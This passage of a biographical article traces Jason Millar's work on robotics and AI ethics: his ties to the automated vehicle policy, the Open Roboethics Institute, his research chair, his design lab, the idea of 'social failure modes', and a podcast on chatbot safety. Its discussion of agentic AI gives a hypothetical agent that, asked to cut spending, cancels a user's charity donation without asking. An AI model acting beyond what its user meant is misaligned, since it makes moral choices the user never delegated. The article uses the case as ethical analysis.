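Stanford did have links to the policy. Gerdes was the first Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Transportation, from February 2016 to January 2017, and helped develop the policy, according to the Computer History Museum's *Chris Gerdes*. In April 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, held a public meeting on its planned guidelines at the CARS building, according to DREDF's *NHTSA Automated Vehicle Operational Guidance Public Meeting* (2016).

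The policy's content is also close to what CARS studied. In a short section on ethics in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, NHTSA warns that programming can unintentionally create a rule with serious ethical consequences. It describes conflicts between safety, mobility and legality, and mentions that settings chosen by an occupant might resolve some of them. It asks manufacturers to make such decisions consciously and to develop their methods openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. Millar would have agreed with most of this, but so would many others in the field, and the section credits neither him nor CARS. The first clear evidence of him at Stanford is also from the following year. He could have contributed earlier, perhaps through a workshop, but that is a guess. The U.S. Department of Transportation later replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety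 2.0*.

### Military robots and the Open Roboethics Institute

On 3 May 2017 Millar spoke at an Open Caucus, a public discussion that the Senate's Liberal members hosted and intended to be non-partisan. Biographies of him describe this as testimony to the Senate of Canada on autonomous weapons, a subject he had already addressed at the United Nations, but it was not a Senate committee hearing. The Senate Liberal Caucus's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2017) lists two other witnesses, Jeremy Littlewood of Carleton's school of international affairs and Ian Glenn, the head of a drone company called ING Robotic Aviation, but does not summarise what any of them said. Kerr, Millar's supervisor, had spoken at the first session of the series five weeks earlier and criticised Canada for not joining the countries that sought a ban on autonomous weapons. Millar may have agreed, but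 Kerr's remarks do not show that he did.

In 2017, the group behind the 2014 reader poll on the tunnel problem incorporated as a non-profit, the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), with AJung Moon, Millar and Shalaleh Rismani as directors, according to the institute's *About Us*. Millar was also its Chief Ethics Analyst. Moon had founded the group in 2012 to study public opinion on robots, and its polls covered homes, cars and weapons.

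Under the three directors, ORI moved from polling towards research and advice. They launched a consultancy and, while running it, developed a method for people to write an ethics strategy for their own AI projects. ORI released the method for free in 2019 as the Foresight into AI Ethics toolkit. The institute does not report how many people have used it or whether it changed what they built.

In 2022 the directors handed ORI over to a new team, with Rismani as executive director. Some former directors stayed on as advisers, and the institute thanks Millar among its founding members and advisers.

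## The University of Ottawa post, the research chair and the ethical design lab

After Stanford, Millar went back to Ottawa as an assistant professor in the Faculty of Engineering. He was still at Stanford in March 2018 and held the Ottawa post by June 2019. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society welcomed him in an undated notice, which gives his title as Assistant Professor in the Ethical Engineering of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The research chair he received soon afterwards has the same name, so the university probably hired him with the chair in mind.

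Millar's main post is among engineers, the people he wants to reach, though someone with a doctorate in applied ethics would more often work in a philosophy department. He also has a cross-appointment (a secondary post) in the Department of Philosophy. He received tenure and became an associate professor on 1 May 2023, according to the University of Ottawa's *Dr. Jason Millar receives tenure* (2023).

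Millar joined the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science but now belongs to the School of Engineering Design and Teaching Innovation. The University of Ottawa's *Professor and staff directory* for the current school lists him among its sixteen professors, Ingenuity Labs gives the same affiliation, and Millar named the school when introducing himself on a podcast in October 2026. The university's other pages are inconsistent. The tenure notice still places him in his original school, and his profile gives the current school at the top but the original one in the text below. None of these sources gives a date for the move.

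### The research chair

Millar holds a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair, which is for emerging researchers who could become leaders in their field. The Canada Research Chairs programme gives universities federal money to attract and keep researchers. A Tier 2 chair is worth 120,000 Canadian dollars a year for five years and can be renewed once, at $100,000 a year, according to the McGill Reporter's *Fifteen new or renewed Canada Research Chairs awarded to McGill*. At those rates, two full terms come to $1.1 million. Tier 1 chairs, for researchers whose peers regard them as world leaders, are worth $200,000 a year for seven years.

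The University of Ottawa (2019) announced the chair on 17 June 2019, several weeks after its first term began. The University of Ottawa (2023) lists that term as 1 May 2019 to 30 April 2024. SSHRC, the social sciences and humanities council, funds the chair, although the natural sciences and engineering council would be the more obvious funder for a professor of engineering. This suggests that the programme saw his research mainly as ethics and policy, even though he does it in an engineering faculty.

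When it announced the chair, the University of Ottawa said Millar's team would study emerging ethical issues in robotics and AI to inform the decisions of engineers and policymakers. The team would involve engineers in research on practical design methods that take ethics into account. It would also research policy that is ethically sound and still supports innovation.

Millar already had some experience of policy work, having co-written a discussion paper that was one of Canada's contributions to a 2018 G7 meeting on AI in Montreal. He later sat on the expert panel for *Choosing Canada's Automotive Future*, a March 2021 report from the Council of Canadian Academies. He had also continued his work on cars, writing a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* on ethics settings, which would let a passenger choose in advance what a car does in a case like the tunnel problem.

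### The renewal

The university has since renewed the chair, almost certainly as one of the 259 new and renewed chairs that the federal government announced on 22 October 2025 (UBC, 2025). The University of Ottawa's notice of the renewal is undated, but it lists Millar with two other renewed chairholders and one new one, Xiangfei Meng, who also received money for research infrastructure. Meng is the only Ottawa researcher on a list of such grants that the Canada Foundation for Innovation (2025) published that same month.

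The announcement came nearly eighteen months after his first term was due to end. A likely explanation is that the term was extended from five years to six, the length of several of Ottawa's Tier 2 terms in the 2023 table. A sixth year would have taken Millar to April 2025, close to when the previous terms of the other two renewals in his group were due to end, in March and June of that year. If so, his second term should last until about spring 2030. If the renewal began on schedule and the government was slow to announce it, the term ends a year earlier. Either way, he cannot renew the Tier 2 chair again.

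The renewed programme keeps the same three areas of work, but the University of Ottawa now describes them in more practical terms. In 2019 the team planned to involve engineers in research on design practices. It now plans to develop "highly practical" frameworks, tools and methods. It also plans to develop policy and policy tools, where before it planned to do policy research. The study of ethical issues now covers "ongoing" issues as well as emerging ones, which makes sense because Millar has been writing about driverless cars since 2014.

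The reasons given for the research have changed more. The 2019 announcement cited a forecast that the world market for robotics and AI would reach $230 billion by 2022, and presented the chair as a contribution to Canada's leadership in the field. The renewal notice focuses on power, and describes automated vehicles, automated weapons and agentic AI as technologies that are changing the relationships between citizens, corporations and states. Weapons were already a subject of Millar's work, so the main addition is agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

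This follows naturally from his earlier work, which was largely about delegation. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to cut the household's monthly spending. The agent finds a cheaper phone contract, which is uncontroversial, but it also cancels a regular donation to a food bank because that is the easiest saving on the list. The user has delegated a moral decision without noticing, much as a patient might with an implanted defibrillator that has no off switch.

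Millar's proportional test is also hard to apply to agents, because it relies on designers to find the serious choices in advance. A defibrillator's designer can do that, but a general-purpose agent works out its own steps and may reach a choice that nobody foresaw. The agent would have to recognise a serious moral choice and stop to ask, so it would be judging what counts as serious instead of the designer. Designers could still require permission for broad kinds of action, such as spending money or cancelling anything. But if the rules are too broad, the agent will interrupt constantly, which the test was supposed to prevent.

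### The Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab

Most of the practical work is supposed to happen at CRAiEDL, which the University of Ottawa's *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab* describes as "built around" Millar's chair. The university says that he directs, leads or runs the lab. It does not call him the founder, though the lab probably began with him, since it was built around his chair. The university gives no founding date, but the lab most likely opened between the 2019 announcement of the chair, which does not mention it, and the tenure notice of May 2023, which does.

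The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which distributes federal money for research infrastructure, funds the lab. The foundation typically pays up to 40% of a project's infrastructure costs, and the university raises the rest from provincial governments, industry and other partners. The university does not give the size of CRAiEDL's grant, but Meng's grant in the 2025 round was $100,828. If it covered the full 40%, about $151,000 had to come from elsewhere. The foundation also supports labs outside the natural sciences. The 2025 round included a Critical Design Lab at York University and a project on digital extremism at the University of Lethbridge.

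The lab's university page lists only Millar as a team member, but he presumably does not work alone. An older University of Ottawa page about the lab invites interested students to contact him, and the renewal notice describes plans to house and train researchers and students from several disciplines there. Neither names any other members, so the size of the group is unclear.

The lab develops concepts, frameworks and tools for responsible design, intended for students, start-ups, larger companies and policymakers. It also works on general and industry-specific policy. This work continues what Millar began with the evaluation tool in his dissertation. In its descriptions of the lab, the university does not name any of the tools, or any engineer, company or government department that has used one. Universities often neglect to update such pages, so some engineers may well use the tools. The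 most important evidence would be a product that came out differently because its designers had used one of the lab's methods, and the descriptions include no such example.

Getting companies to use such methods probably requires working closely with them. 3BL Media's *University of Ottawa AI Initiative Investigates Inclusion, Regulation*, a story about a wider research programme at the university, describes Millar's goal as designing ethical frameworks with industry. Engineers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their deadlines and paperwork. However, a framework that depends on a company's cooperation can improve how the company builds a product, but is less likely to lead to the conclusion that the company should not build it at all. Millar's first ethical question as an engineer, about his part in a guided bomb, was closer to the question of whether to build something than how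 to build it.

### Social failure modes

Any method for engineers' daily work also has to use ideas that engineers recognise. Millar offers one such idea in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, which Toronto Metropolitan University's biography of him lists as "Social Failure Modes in Technology and the Ethics of AI: An Engineering Perspective".

A failure mode is a way something can stop doing its job, such as a seal leaking, a sensor freezing or a battery overheating. Before building a product, engineers commonly list its possible failures, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and change the design to deal with the worst. In a social failure mode, the technology fails because it clashes with the social norms of the people around it, even if all its parts work.

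A robot that looks after an elderly man at home might tell his daughter whenever he skips his medication. A conventional analysis would cover a broken camera or an undelivered message, but an analysis of social failures would also cover how the man might react to being reported. He may feel that the robot is spying on him and start hiding his pills or unplug the machine, which would leave him less safe than a robot that reported less. The designer can treat this like any other serious and fairly likely failure, and change the design so that the robot first reminds the man and reports only the lapses he has agreed to share.

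The idea is very close to Millar's earlier one of "socially awkward technology". The newer term is more useful to an engineer because "awkward" only describes the product, while "failure mode" also implies a procedure for dealing with the problem. It also makes the ethical problem part of the engineer's ordinary job, since even an engineer who thinks privacy is someone else's responsibility will accept that a product has failed if people unplug it.

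The comparison with physical failure has limits. A leaking seal is a failure in any country, but privacy norms vary between families and change over time. The designer of the care robot would have to ask patients and their relatives what they expect, and their answers might conflict. Norms can also be bad. If customers in some town expect a security robot to follow members of a minority around a shop, a robot that treats everyone equally would violate local expectations, but that shouldn't count as a defect.

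It also matters whose norms the designer considers. A guided bomb that hits its target has not failed by the standards of the air force that bought it, but it has by the standards of the people it was dropped on. Some products also do harm without violating anyone's norms, at least at first, because their users like them. Looking for social failure modes is therefore a good way to find one large group of ethical problems, but a product could pass the analysis and still be one that nobody should make.

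### Safety and chatbots

Millar discussed the gap between engineers and ethicists again on 14 October 2026, on the podcast *Wonks and War Rooms*, hosted by Elizabeth Dubois, who studies politics and technology at the University of Ottawa. According to the episode summary in PolCommTech's *Season 8 Episode 3* (2026), he and Dubois talked about how engineers and ethicists mean different things by words such as "safety", and how this leaves harms such as misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots unaddressed.

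The difference is easiest to see with a product that works. For an engineer designing brakes, safety means that they are very unlikely to fail in a way that injures somebody, which can be tested. But a lonely man might talk to a chatbot for six hours a day and gradually stop seeing his friends. The service has not crashed or leaked his data, and its answers may all have been polite and accurate, so an engineer looking for malfunctions will find none. An ethicist would say that the product is harming him, and might add that this is because it works so well.

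This is also a hard case for social failure modes because the man himself has no complaint. Millar had anticipated part of the problem years earlier, when he warned about social robots designed to win people's affection. "Unaddressed" is probably too strong for the whole industry, since some AI companies now test their chatbots for emotional reliance. But these tests require someone to decide how much reliance is too much, which engineering alone can't determine.

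The conversation also covered incentives, regulation and engineering culture. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot longer has a financial reason not to look hard for dependence among its users. An engineer who made the chatbot encourage users to log off could be doing the right thing and still miss a quarterly target.

The published summary is confusing about Millar's view of regulation. It says he argues that policymakers "shouldn't assume engineers will get this right with regulation", which literally means that regulation would not be enough. More likely, "with" is a slip for "without", and he was arguing that engineers will not solve these problems unless governments make rules. That reading fits his view in 2016 that governments should take a larger role in decisions about driverless cars. It also fits the episode's further reading, which mentions the history of seat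 belts, a safety feature that became universal largely because the law required it. The same list includes Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill that stalled at the beginning of 2025.
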